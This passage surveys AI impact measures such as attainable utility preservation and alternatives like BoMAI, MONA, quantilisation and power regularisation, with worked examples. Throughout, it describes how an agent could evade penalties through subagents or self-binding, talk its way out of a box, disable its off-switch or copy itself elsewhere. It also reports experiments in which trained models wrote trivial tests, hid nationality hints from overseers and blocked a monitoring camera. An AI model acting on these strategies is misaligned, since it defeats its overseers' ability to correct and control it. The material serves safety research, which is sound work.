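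Armstrong thought this undermined the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability, because AUP was supposed to limit the agent's power, while relative reachability was supposed to keep enough options open. The part that fails is the penalty on increases, which Turner and colleagues had added to deal with shutdown. Turner's final own-goal formula is in the worst position in the table because it uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only increases.

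Switching to the inaction baseline would help with losses, but it would also bring back the problem where the agent rescues a vase and then returns it to the conveyor belt.

### Self-binding without a subagent

Armstrong points out that V* is a maximum over the agent's possible future actions, so an agent that can rule out some of those actions can change its own V*. Building a subagent is one way to do this. In the button world, a robot that could stop itself from turning while it walked could take the short route past the red button. It couldn't turn towards the button, so its attainable utility for the red goal wouldn't rise.

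A self-imposed limit also reduces the penalty in the paperclip workshop. Gaining a tenth machine had an auxiliary-goal penalty of 18, half of which came from the agent becoming better at making staples. Suppose the agent first fits a lock that permanently prevents it from making staples on more than nine machines. Fitting the lock has no penalty, because making staples on nine machines was already as good as spending a day gaining a tenth. When the agent then takes the tenth machine, its ability to make staples stays the same, and the penalty falls to 9. The lock can't remove the remaining 9, which comes from a loss of ability.

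The paperclip agent locks itself out of making staples, which it never meant to do, so it loses only the day it takes to fit the lock. People, by contrast, usually bind themselves to resist temptation, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

Armstrong describes this as time inconsistency, because the agent benefits from restricting its future self. He showed that the problem comes from optimising over the agent's own actions, not from resetting the baseline at each step. If designers kept the list of actions fixed and recorded the lock as part of the state, the agent would be technically consistent, but it would still have a reason to enter the locked state.

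### Proposed repairs

Turner hoped that basing the penalty on the agent's own goal, R, would remove the incentive to build a subagent. He argued that a subagent could keep the penalty at zero only by destroying the agent's ability to get more of R. A commenter replied that the subagent could cripple the agent, so that all the agent's actions had the same effect, and then maximise R itself. V* would then be equally high whether the agent acted or did nothing, so the penalty would be zero.

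This reply and the timing argument together answer Turner's objection. He basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis and wondered whether another design might remove the incentive. He listed the incentive to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible among the main remaining problems.

Longer rollouts help more, but only if the designers choose the right policy for the agent to follow during them. If that policy involves anything other than doing nothing, the subagent can preserve the agent's attainable utility while the agent follows the policy, then act freely once the agent departs from it, as the real agent does by staying idle.

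If the rollout policy is also to do nothing, the subagent can't tell the imagined future from the real one. Armstrong concluded that this in effect turns the stepwise baseline into the inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists. The penalty on losses then works, but the penalty on gains still mostly fails. With a rollout of fixed length, the subagent could also stay idle until the rollout ends.

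Another commenter on Turner's proposal suggested comparing the agent's action with a random one. The agent could no longer make the penalty vanish just by choosing the no-op, because a random action might give the subagent different instructions. Turner worried that an agent able to predict the random action could make it nearly optimal. A reply pointed out that the designers could average over all actions instead of picking one.

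The commenter who had suggested the random baseline later concluded that it wouldn't help if there were many actions, because the agent could arrange for most of them to keep the subagent working. Suppose a subagent is worth 100, and 99 of the agent's 100 actions keep it running while the other stops it for good. A random action is then worth 99 on average, so keeping the subagent running counts as a gain of only 1. If the subagent has crippled the agent, every action leads to the same result and the gain is zero.

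Designers might try adding the subagent's abilities to the penalty, but they would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong points out that the robot could build something with no mind, or send a boulder rolling down the short corridor. The penalty would then have to include what the boulder could achieve if it "decided" to turn south, which makes no sense. A subagent with a fixed program is hard to distinguish from the boulder, since neither will turn.

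One reader of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* considered removing the penalty's comparison with doing nothing. The agent would then lose reward whenever anyone was well placed to achieve the auxiliary goal, so a powerful subagent would increase the penalty. But the reader saw that the agent would also have a reason to stop people from becoming good at that goal, because the penalty doesn't distinguish people from subagents.

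Another reader of Turner's proposal suggested that the underlying fault is treating the agent as separate from its environment. On this view, the penalty only measures what the agent does to the outside world, so it can miss an internal change such as a decision to restrict itself. Turner found this plausible, and therefore thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution.

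*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this separation "dualistic". It treats making tools, building successors and learning, all ways an agent can improve, as part of the same basic problem of being an agent that persists and learns over time. Armstrong's boulder fits this view because it could count as a tool, a crude subagent or just a consequence of the robot's push. This view explains why changing the baseline doesn't solve the problem, but it doesn't supply a replacement for V*.

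Turner called the gap between an agent's measured and actual power the primary open challenge in impact measurement. Armstrong joked that, judging by the history of impact measures, he could always break the next one. But he found AUP harder to break than usual, and was surprised that its protection against losing power survived. He hoped AUP could work for superintelligent agents, but expected it wouldn't.

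### Later formal work

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) discusses penalties that preserve an agent's abilities, such as one that applies if the agent loses the ability to produce electric cars. According to the paper, when resources are limited and the future is uncertain, such penalties should encourage the agent to build only subagents that it can easily stop or redirect. This agrees with Armstrong's result that a penalty on losses favours a subagent the agent controls. But the paper says that proving mathematically that an agent will create and control subagents safely is still a largely open problem.

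The review *Low impact agency* (2023) also finds that subagents don't directly break measures based on reachability. Nor does a subagent let the agent evade measures like twenty billion questions, which track the world instead of the agent. The review cautions, however, that under these measures a gain in power still makes the agent more capable of having a large impact.

Nayebi gives a formal guarantee that covers subagents. One requirement is that anything the agent builds must also respect shutdown commands. For agents that create copies or successors over many steps, a theorem bounds the probability of a safety violation if the errors in learning and planning are small. The guarantee is for the full five-part utility, which ranks other safeguards above the AUP penalty, so it doesn't show that AUP alone could stop an agent from gaining power through a subagent.

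## Cases where useful capability and dangerous power are hard to tell apart

An agent that builds a subagent hides a gain in power from the penalty. In more ordinary cases the agent hides nothing, but a dangerous gain changes its attainable utilities by the same amount as a useful one, or by less.

### Learning and acquiring

In Krakovna's example, an AI designs viruses in a laboratory. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each design and finishes one a day. If it spends a day reading biology textbooks, it earns nothing that day but can finish two designs a day from then on. It could also finish an extra design today by skipping the safety checks, but a virus might escape. The laboratory is automated and would keep running through a pandemic.

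For the auxiliary-goal penalty, suppose the designers chose two goals. One gives 1 for each vaccine, which the agent designs at the same rate as viruses, and the other gives 1 for each day that the nearby town is healthy. With γ = 0.9, the penalties are:

| Action | Own-goal penalty | Auxiliary-goal penalty, before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Read for a day | 1.11λ | 1.8 |
| Skip the checks, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape | 0 | 0.009 |
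| Skip the checks, with a certain escape | 0 | 9 |

Reading raises the value of the next state from 18 to 20, so the own-goal penalty applies. Skipping the checks incurs no penalty, because the extra design counts as immediate reward and the pandemic leaves the agent's prospects unchanged. At a high λ, the agent would stop reading and keep skipping the checks.

The auxiliary-goal penalty does better if the agent knows that the virus will escape. But Krakovna's pandemic is an accident, and the penalty can deter only the risks that the agent predicts. If the agent puts the chance of an escape at 1 in 1,000, the penalty for reading is 200 times the penalty for the action that might kill everyone in the town. The designers must also have chosen a goal that involves the town, because with the vaccine goal alone, the penalty would be zero for the pandemic too.

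Krakovna's objection assumes that the value estimates reflect what the agent knows. The exact V* is a maximum over every policy, including one that types out a perfect virus without reading anything first, so reading wouldn't change it. A penalty based on the exact V* would therefore ignore all learning, including learning to pick the laboratory's locks. A penalty based on a realistic estimate would apply both to learning biology and to learning to pick locks.

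The example also tests the claim that catastrophe requires power gain, though Turner's conjecture allows for exceptions. Turner argues that a very capable agent would avoid trouble while people have power over it, but this gives the virus designer a reason to be careful only if it expects people to survive and respond. If it doesn't, its best action today is to skip the checks, and the catastrophe is optimal because skipping them yields one extra design.

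How common such cases are matters more than whether they exist. A reader in the thread *Human values are complicated and fragile* worried that people would accept a weak reading of the conjecture and then assume a strong one. People teleported to the moon would tend to die from lack of oxygen, but that doesn't mean they would tend to survive if they had oxygen. Similarly, removing an agent's incentive to gain power makes it safe only if there are no other dangers. Krakovna's intuition is that the world is fragile enough for other dangers to matter.

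### Gaining resources and using them

Another reader raised a related worry with Turner, that an agent can do great damage with what it already has. In the reader's example, an agent makes self-replicating machines to produce a pile of paperclips and doesn't spend time on a way to stop them, so they consume the world. In a second version, the agent deliberately turns the whole world into paperclips. The agent might be unable to control the machines once they were loose, and afterwards it would have only paperclips to work with, so it could end up with less power than it started with. The reader added that if the agent could easily invent such machines, making them might not give it any new power.

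Suppose the machines convert the world within a single step, for a reward of 1,000, and nothing more is possible afterwards. The agent's optimal value is 1,000 before the release and zero after it. The own-goal formula penalises only increases, so it does not penalise the release. Turner wanted an agent to be free to use up one-off opportunities for reward, but here that freedom lets the agent convert the whole world.

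If the first paperclips arrived a day after the release, the penalty would be 1.11λ, the same as for any other unrewarded step that was the agent's best action. A λ high enough to outweigh the reward would then stop the agent, but it would also stop much harmless work.

The auxiliary-goal penalty suits this case better, because turning the world into paperclips would ruin almost every other goal. The reader thought that a penalty covering many goals would probably prevent such catastrophes, while an agent under the own-goal penalty might put a barrier around its own factories and let the machines consume everything outside. A penalty with survival as the only auxiliary goal would fail similarly, since an agent behind the barrier could survive as well as before.

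Turner had distinguished using resources from gaining them. When the reader objected that an agent could still do great damage by using resources, he pointed to the conjecture, which holds that an agent that hasn't gained power usually lacks either the means or a reason to do damage on that scale. This reply is more convincing for an agent that starts with nine paperclip machines than for one that starts with a virus laboratory. Neither penalty applies to abilities the agent already has from its designers, because doing nothing leaves those abilities in place. The designers therefore have to limit the agent's starting resources some other way.

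### Potential and actual power

An agent's optimal value already reflects plans it hasn't carried out, so Turner expected that confining a superintelligent agent to an isolated computer would barely lower that value.

Suppose an agent in such a box could talk its way out in a certain number of steps and would receive no reward until it got out. Let its optimal value outside be 1 and the discount factor γ be 0.99.

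| Steps needed to escape | Value inside the box | Rise once outside | Total own-goal penalty for escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 64λ |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.7λ |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0λ |

The more easily the agent can escape, the less its value rises when it does. Rescaling the penalty doesn't reverse this, because the agent incurs a penalty of about λ on each step, and an agent that is better at escaping takes fewer steps. The same would be true of an auxiliary goal that the agent could pursue only outside the box, since the goal's attainable utility would already include the escape.

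Turner conjectures that going from 0.9 to 0.99 of attainable utility is more dangerous than going from 0.5 to 0.9. If that is right, a penalty proportional to the rise, with coefficient λ, would penalise the more dangerous improvement less (0.09λ compared with 0.4λ).

Turner's rescaled formula removes this disadvantage but doesn't reverse it. If each improvement is the agent's best unrewarded action at the time, both get the same penalty, λ/γ. A designer who wanted the later improvement to have the larger penalty could base the penalty on how far the agent falls short of the maximum. The earlier improvement cuts this shortfall by a factor of 5, from 0.5 to 0.1, and the later one cuts it by a factor of 10, from 0.1 to 0.01. Multiplying λ by the natural logarithm of each factor would give penalties of 1.6λ and 2.3λ.

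Turner didn't propose this, and it would make sense only where his conjecture holds. A chess program that goes from winning 90% of its games to winning 99% has only become better at chess. The conjecture seems more plausible for an agent that still falls short because people might interfere with it, but the agent's value for R doesn't show why it falls short.

### Serving the user and escaping correction

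Designers want an agent to get better at its job without becoming harder to correct. Suppose an office agent receives a reward of 1 a day for keeping a firm's accounts, and there is a 2% chance each day that the owner will switch it off for good. A better accounting program would raise its daily reward to 1.18. Internet access would raise it to the same level, but would also let the agent spend a day copying itself to a computer that the owner doesn't control. The agent could instead disable the off-switch and keep receiving 1 a day.

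The table gives the agent's optimal values after each change, assuming that it can't make any of the others. The survival goal gives a reward of 1 for each day the agent is on, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Change | Value for its own goal | Value for survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Better program | 10 | 8.5 |
| Internet access | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| Off-switch disabled | 10 | 10 |

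Installing the better program helps the agent's own goal as much as disabling the switch does. If each takes an unrewarded day, the own-goal penalty is 1.11λ for either. The auxiliary-goal penalty has the advantage that its survival goal distinguishes the two actions, since a better program doesn't help the agent stay on. However, if the agent could disable the switch tomorrow instead, the penalty's ordinary one-step comparison would capture only a small part of the difference.

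Internet access is harder to classify. The agent may want it only to look up tax rates, but access raises the agent's value for survival almost as much as disabling the switch would. Turner considered the objection that AUP penalises an agent for connecting to the internet, which most people wouldn't consider a big impact. He answered that the penalty measures impact on the agent, and that internet access greatly changes what the agent can do.

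Even if the measurement is justified, the designers must still decide whether to give the agent internet access. They may be happy to do so if they can monitor the agent and revoke its access. Being able to revoke access would lower the agent's value for survival only if the designers could do it before the agent had copied itself. If they give the agent access without being asked, there is no penalty, because the agent would also have received access by doing nothing. The agent would be penalised for asking, even though the designers would still make the decision.

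Some proposals for safe AI need the agent to gain power for the people it serves. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote that catastrophes mostly come from AI systems failing to pursue widely useful subgoals effectively on our behalf. Jessica Taylor suggested estimating what kinds of power an unaligned system would try to acquire, then designing an aligned system to acquire them for its user. Under this plan, an agent that earned money for its user could incur the same penalty as one that meant to keep it, because the penalties measure what the agent could do with the money. The penalties would differ only if the user's control limited the agent's options.

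### Absolute and relative power

The workshop agent could build its tenth machine from scrap or take it from the firm next door. If both options take a day, the own-goal penalty is 1.11λ and the auxiliary-goal penalty is 18 before scaling, whichever the agent chooses. The firm's attainable utility for clips stays at 10 if the agent builds the machine and falls to zero if the agent takes it, but neither penalty includes this loss.

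Adding the neighbour's goal to the auxiliary set wouldn't help much. Turner imagines someone who takes over another person's settlement, fortifies it and hires guards to keep the owner out. The occupant could still give the owner what she wants by leaving, but as Turner points out, this doesn't mean that the occupant will. An agent that took the neighbour's machine could likewise give her the clips it made, so its attainable utility for the goal "1 for each clip the neighbour receives" might not fall.

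Giving the agent the same reward function as the neighbour would not help either, if each is rewarded for their own share. In Turner's example, two agents are each rewarded for drinking coffee, so they have the same goal in a sense but compete for the coffee. He makes the same point about two agents that are each rewarded for their own power, since each can gain more by removing the other.

People can also lose control without any agent gaining it. Turner describes an event so traumatic that people can no longer get what they want, while AI systems and trout are unaffected. He argues that such an event would show how delicate human psychology is, not that people's attainable utility is delicate in general. But a measure of the agent's ability could miss this harm. If the agent caused the trauma and could still pursue its own goal and the auxiliary goals as well as before, both penalties would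 be zero.

Designers could measure people's attainable utilities directly, but Shah thought penalising every change in them would be a mistake, because the AI would then never help anyone. Penalising only losses would allow help, but the agent would still have to identify people and estimate what they could do, which AUP was meant to avoid. Turner's conjecture also leaves out the combined effect of many people deploying similar agents. A hundred agents that each gained a modest amount of power could together leave people with little control.

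### Whether a useful penalty can be independent of values

These distinctions would be easier to draw with some information about what people want. Shah argued that no measure of impact can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan, and leave the agent able to do useful things, though any two of these are possible together. For example, a large enough fixed penalty on every action other than doing nothing uses no information about values and prevents catastrophe, but the agent never does anything.

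Shah gave the example of an agent designing a robot to care for elderly people. He expected that AUP would either prevent the agent from producing a good design or allow some catastrophic plan, partly because the design itself might help people work out how to build a dangerous general AI. He acknowledged that he hadn't proved this, and later made the more cautious claim that anyone who proposes a measure should explain why the argument doesn't apply to it.

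Turner thought it was too early to call the problem impossible, because people struggle to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it". He also said that critics had found methods that AUP rules out, but no goal that required such methods. In the version they were discussing, people's reactions also affected the penalty, since an action that made people more likely to switch the agent off would change the agent's attainable utilities. Shah liked this feature, but thought that if AUP relied mainly on it, AUP would be a way of learning values and no longer a neutral measure.

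On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna said she largely agreed with Shah. The host, Daniel Filan, had compared a butterfly that changes the world's weather a year later by flapping its wings with an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city. Both change a great deal, and it is hard to explain why only the hurricane should count without mentioning that people care about the city. Krakovna added Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which people might mind only if the water was special.

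Armstrong makes a similar argument in *simplified preferences needed simplified preferences*. Every change is irreversible in some respect, so a designer has to explain why an agent should preserve vases but may disturb the convection currents in the room. He concludes that the set of goals the penalty is based on must partly reflect human values. Krakovna expected most random goals in the real world to depend on things like the positions of air molecules, which would make them useless for protecting vases.

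Turner replied that AUP measures changes in the agent's abilities, not changes in the world. Suppose the auxiliary goals are random preferences about pixel colours in the agent's camera. If the agent irreversibly paints part of a wall yellow, it can still satisfy a dislike of yellow by looking elsewhere, so the penalty is small. But seizing control of the building would help it arrange almost any picture. Turner therefore expected AUP to detect large changes in power even when the auxiliary goals are meaningless.

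This works best for power over things the agent can observe. Another commenter imagined an agent whose goal is to beat a friend at online Go. If the agent secretly replaces the friend with a weak program but leaves the friend's name on the screen, a goal defined by the screen is as easy to achieve as before. Similarly, a pandemic in the town might not change how easily the agent can achieve a goal about the pixels in the virus laboratory's camera.

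Krakovna doubted that it was worth insisting that the measure be independent of human values. In her view, designing the measure only needs to be easier than learning human values in full. She suggested describing the world as coarsely as possible while still separating the states that people value differently. Such a description might include the colour of a vase but leave out the positions of its molecules. A household robot might learn suitable features from the tasks people give it. The designers could then define auxiliary goals over those features and give more weight to the goals that matter most to people.

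This may take less than full value learning. Armstrong pointed out that people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact, so the measure needs to capture only part of what each of them values. Shah and colleagues also developed a method that infers people's preferences from the state of the world when the agent arrives. If a room is full of intact vases, for example, somebody has probably taken care not to break them. Krakovna wasn't certain that the task would be easier, but she thought a separate term for low impact would at least make the reward function easier for people to interpret.

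The best reply to Shah is that the measure doesn't have to match people's judgment of every action. Under Turner's safety-margin theorem, it needs only a wide enough gap between the penalties for acceptable plans and those for catastrophic ones. The penalties for the bucket, the vase and the convection currents can be wrong if they are all small compared with the penalty for a takeover. The designers use their values to decide which plans are acceptable, but they don't have to write those values into the formula. They also need to know only the lowest penalty that any catastrophe could have, not how bad each one would be.

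This turns Shah's claim into a question about how large the gap is for a particular measure. Shah expected no gap for AUP. He thought a strong penalty would block most interesting plans, both useful and catastrophic, and that weakening it enough to allow the useful ones would also allow the catastrophic ones.

The own-goal penalty has no such gap in the virus laboratory, where reading has a penalty of 1.11λ and a pandemic has none. The auxiliary-goal penalty is five times as large for a pandemic that is certain to happen as for reading, which would be enough if the acceptable plans differed in utility by more than 0.2 on the theorem's scale. But that factor of five depends on the designers choosing a goal about the town's health, and it disappears when the agent assigns a low probability to an escape.

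Krakovna also warned that a measure could pass its tests but fail to cover some important cases. Designers who trusted it might then leave out more useful safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve each experiment in the virus laboratory.

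## Other formal ways to limit an agent's power

An agent under an AUP penalty can still plan any distance ahead, and its designers rely on the penalty to make dangerous plans score poorly. They can also shorten the period over which the agent collects reward, make it search less hard for the best plan, or measure changes in people's power instead of the agent's.

### Rewards that stop when the door opens

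An agent has no use for power that arrives after its last reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses this idea in a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses a button to leave, the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps, and the episode ends before the door opens.

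The agent maximises its total reward for the current episode and ignores later episodes. It can plan freely within an episode, so it can do jobs like the three-move errand in the corridor, which the own-goal penalty discouraged. The design is meant to make power outside the room useless, without measuring it, because the agent's rewards for the episode are already fixed by the time its actions can affect anything there.

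Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. The agent has to learn where its rewards come from. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator types, or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both theories fit its experience if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. Under the second theory, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the stored number.

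Cohen and colleagues discourage the second theory by making the agent favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory during an episode gets a prior weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. Memory use between episodes is not limited, so a model's representation of the outside world can be updated then. If tracking the outside world during an episode takes ten extra cells, β = 0.5 cuts a model's weight by a factor of about 1,000, and β = 0.1 cuts it by a factor of ten billion.

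They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true model. As indirect support for this assumption, they found that memory use increased with environment size among the better programs on a public reinforcement-learning leaderboard. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes. The agent consults the mentor less and less over time.

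The agent would have to consider models that simulate the entire world, so nobody could run it. The theorems also describe only the agent's eventual behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to plan anything there.

BoMAI deals with subagents better than AUP does, because it has no penalty to evade and a subagent outside the room can't increase the current episode's reward. But the agent also has no incentive to avoid damage outside the room. It has a reason to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can check. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, since operators who discover a bad answer can try again and can ask the agent to argue against its next proposal. That seems reasonable for most advice, but less so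 for a virus design that the operator takes out of the room and makes.

### Approval in place of foresight

Rohin Shah's complaint about greedy agents was that they would be useless. He is the senior author of a paper that proposes a way to make them useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, train an agent to choose the action with the highest

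r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training never uses later rewards to adjust an earlier action, so any reward for thinking ahead has to come from the overseer.

In the workshop, making clips earns 9 today. The overseer might assign an approval of 12 to building a tenth machine from scrap and zero to taking the neighbour's. The agent would then build the machine and leave the neighbour's alone, whereas both AUP penalties treated the two plans alike. MONA doesn't need a formula for power, because the overseer decides which gains are acceptable.

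This is a form of reward shaping, and it has the weakness that the reader of Turner's proposal described. The agent earns nothing for steps whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant, which MONA would probably never have learned. But they argue that the agent can do more than imitate people, because judging a plan is easier than devising it and carrying it out.

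A MONA agent can provably gain from influencing its current state, immediate reward and approval, but not from influencing any later state or reward. An ordinary agent can gain from influencing all of these. The MONA agent therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its present action, but not to use that action to prepare a later deception.

They tested this in three settings, giving ordinary training and MONA the same rewards:

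- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little, and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a good set that the researchers had kept back.
- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and its decisions got worse when the researchers changed the nationality on the form. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference.
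- In a gridworld, an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

The gridworld comes closest to power gain, because the agent can block the camera that would have stopped it. It is also where the researchers varied the quality of the overseer's approval. With perfect approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the job properly. As they added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, but when it looked too far ahead, it blocked the camera again.

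The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model would make from each summary. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, because these hints led the frozen copy to better decisions.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that looked up the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately and too short for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous. This is Hubinger's condition again, and meeting it might require very short steps if the agent is very capable. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

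### Choosing from the best few per cent

Quantilisation limits how selective an agent can be without changing its goal or horizon. The agent takes the best fraction, q, of a reference distribution of plans, P, and picks one of them at random in proportion to P. It chooses a plan x in that fraction with probability P(x)/q, and any other plan with probability zero. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, plans tied at the threshold share the remaining probability.

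So no plan is more than 1/q times as likely as under P. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is also at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent copied P, and this bound holds without anyone having to define harm.

The four plans from the discussion of λ show how this works. Suppose a person running the workshop would do nothing 20% of the time, run the nine machines 70% of the time, borrow a tenth machine 9.99% of the time, and take over every machine in town 0.01% of the time.

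| q | Do nothing or run the machines | Borrow a machine | Take over the town | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the person) | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.70 |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

At q = 0.1 the agent gets nearly all the benefit available without the takeover. Reducing q to 0.01 makes a takeover ten times as likely and adds almost no benefit. Because the bound applies to each choice separately, an agent that chose a new plan every day at q = 0.1 would have a 63% chance of picking the takeover at least once in 1,000 days.

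Quantilisation works better than AUP for a boxed agent that can talk its way out. The more easily such an agent could escape, the less its optimal value rises when it does, and so the less AUP penalises the escape. A quantiliser's chance of escaping depends on how often the reference person would try to, however good the agent is at planning. Its chance of building an elaborate subagent also depends on how often that person would do so, and few people would think of it.

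However, the bound limits good plans as much as bad ones. If one plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in 10,000 times. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limiting the amount of optimisation for a similar reason, which is that it restricts all of the agent's planning and significantly reduces performance. The paper is more favourable to myopic training, which can preserve performance over short periods.

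The protection this bound gives also depends on how safe the reference distribution is. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilisation to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if you can't vouch for any particular apple. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. MIRI's example of a badly specified goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether this causes a crash. If the reference distribution is based on traders who sometimes take risks that could cause a crash, and those risks pay well, the quantiliser will take them more often than the traders do.

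### Power over teammates

Neither AUP penalty counted the neighbour's loss when the agent took her machine. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define power as something one agent has over another. Agent j's power over agent i is the amount by which j could reduce i's expected return by acting as badly as possible towards i for one step:

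power of j over i = (i's return if j acts as expected) − (i's return if j does its worst for one step)

Each agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that the others have over it. In one example, an agent can choose X, which earns 3 but lets its partner reduce that reward to zero, or Y, which earns a safe 2. X is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers Y when λ is above 1/3.

Li and Dennis wanted teams that could survive the failure of one member. They prove that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in which each agent makes the best tradeoff it can, given what the others do. The usual theorem doesn't apply directly because the penalty depends on the agents' strategies as well as their actions, so they describe an equivalent game in which an adversary may take over a teammate for one randomly chosen step.

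That game also inspired a training method, Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), in which an adversary sometimes controls the teammate's moves. A second method, Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM), estimates the penalty at every step and subtracts it from the reward. PRIM requires a simulator that can be reset to an earlier state to try a different move.

They tested both in a cooking game where one agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. Each soup needs three of the same ingredient, and neither agent can take an ingredient out of a pot. The agents get the most reward when one uses a nearby shared pot and the other uses a private pot further away, but then the agent with the private pot can ruin the other's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. In a second version, a wrong ingredient causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000.

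| Version | Training | Task reward | Power over first agent | Power over second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, λ = 0.25 | Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary, λ = 0.25 | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Ordinary, λ = 0.25 | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion, λ = 0.0001 | Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, λ = 0.0001 | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
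| Explosion, λ = 0.0001 | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

PRIM reduced the reward by about a tenth, and removed most of the power in the ordinary version of the game and nearly all of it in the explosive version. SBPR failed in the explosive version because the adversary almost never acted at λ = 0.0001, so the agents had little chance to learn from it. These results are averages over five runs of a small game, but the differences for PRIM are large.

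The measure does capture the threat to the neighbour. If the workshop agent could seize her machine in one step, its power over her would be 10, her entire return, and building a machine from scrap wouldn't add to this. But once the agent had taken the machine, its power over her would be zero, because it couldn't lower her return any further. Li and Dennis acknowledge that if all of j's actions are equally bad for i, j has no power over i. In their cooperative games, the shared task reward accounts for the loss, but the workshop agent doesn't share the neighbour's reward.

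The direction of the penalty matters even more for AI safety. Each agent is penalised for the power that others have over it, so an AI trained this way alongside people would lose reward because they could switch it off. This would give it another reason to disable the switch. Protecting people would instead require penalising the AI for its power over them, and the designers would need to know the people's rewards to do that. The measure also misses any harm that takes two or more steps of hostile action, a limitation that Li and Dennis leave for future work.

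### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi's five-part utility is a weighted sum. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights on waiting for approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, the AUP penalty and the task, and the task reward lies between −B and B, the conditions for the single-round theorem are

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + B·α₅

α₄ > (2B/c)·α₅

where c is the size of the smallest AUP loss that must outweigh the task. The weights must also be in descending order.

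For example, with B = 1 and c = 0.1, weights of 100, 60, 50, 40 and 1 meet the conditions. The first part is 1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off, which makes a difference of 200 points at a weight of 100. By not waiting, the agent could gain at most 100 points from the truth part, 40 from the AUP part and 2 from the task. Waiting therefore scores at least 58 points more, however useful the action is.

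A version of the theorem covers parts that the agent has learned imperfectly. The probability that the agent lies, fails to wait or incurs an AUP penalty is at most C·ε, where ε is the planner's shortfall plus four times the largest error in the learned utility, and C depends on the weights. For the weights above, C is about 0.53. If the planner's shortfall and the largest error are both 0.02 points, the bound is about 5%. If the largest error is 1 point, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, even though 1 point is small compared with the total utility's range of about 400 points. The error must also stay small for every possible history, including ones unlike anything in training.

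Nayebi proves separately that no single reward function can make an agent fully correctable across a class of environments with an off action, a way for the agent to rewrite its own rewards, and catastrophes that earn positive reward. The five parts still add up to a single number, so keeping them separate is not enough by itself. The single-round game has no action for rewriting rewards, so the theorem for that game doesn't show that the design keeps an agent from rewriting them.

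This design can distinguish the office agent's better accounting program from a disabled off-switch, because it has a separate term for the switch. It offers less protection in the virus laboratory, where a person who didn't know about the risk of an escape would approve the experiment. Nayebi shows that an agent can be perfectly correctable and still do more harm than good on average. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the person always switches the agent off when that is the better choice given what they know, and that switching it off at the start is at least harmless on average.

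The AUP term also differs from Turner's. Nayebi defines doing nothing as leaving the world exactly as it is, so the penalty includes changes that would have happened anyway. Over many steps, this could lead an agent to interfere as the sushi agent did.

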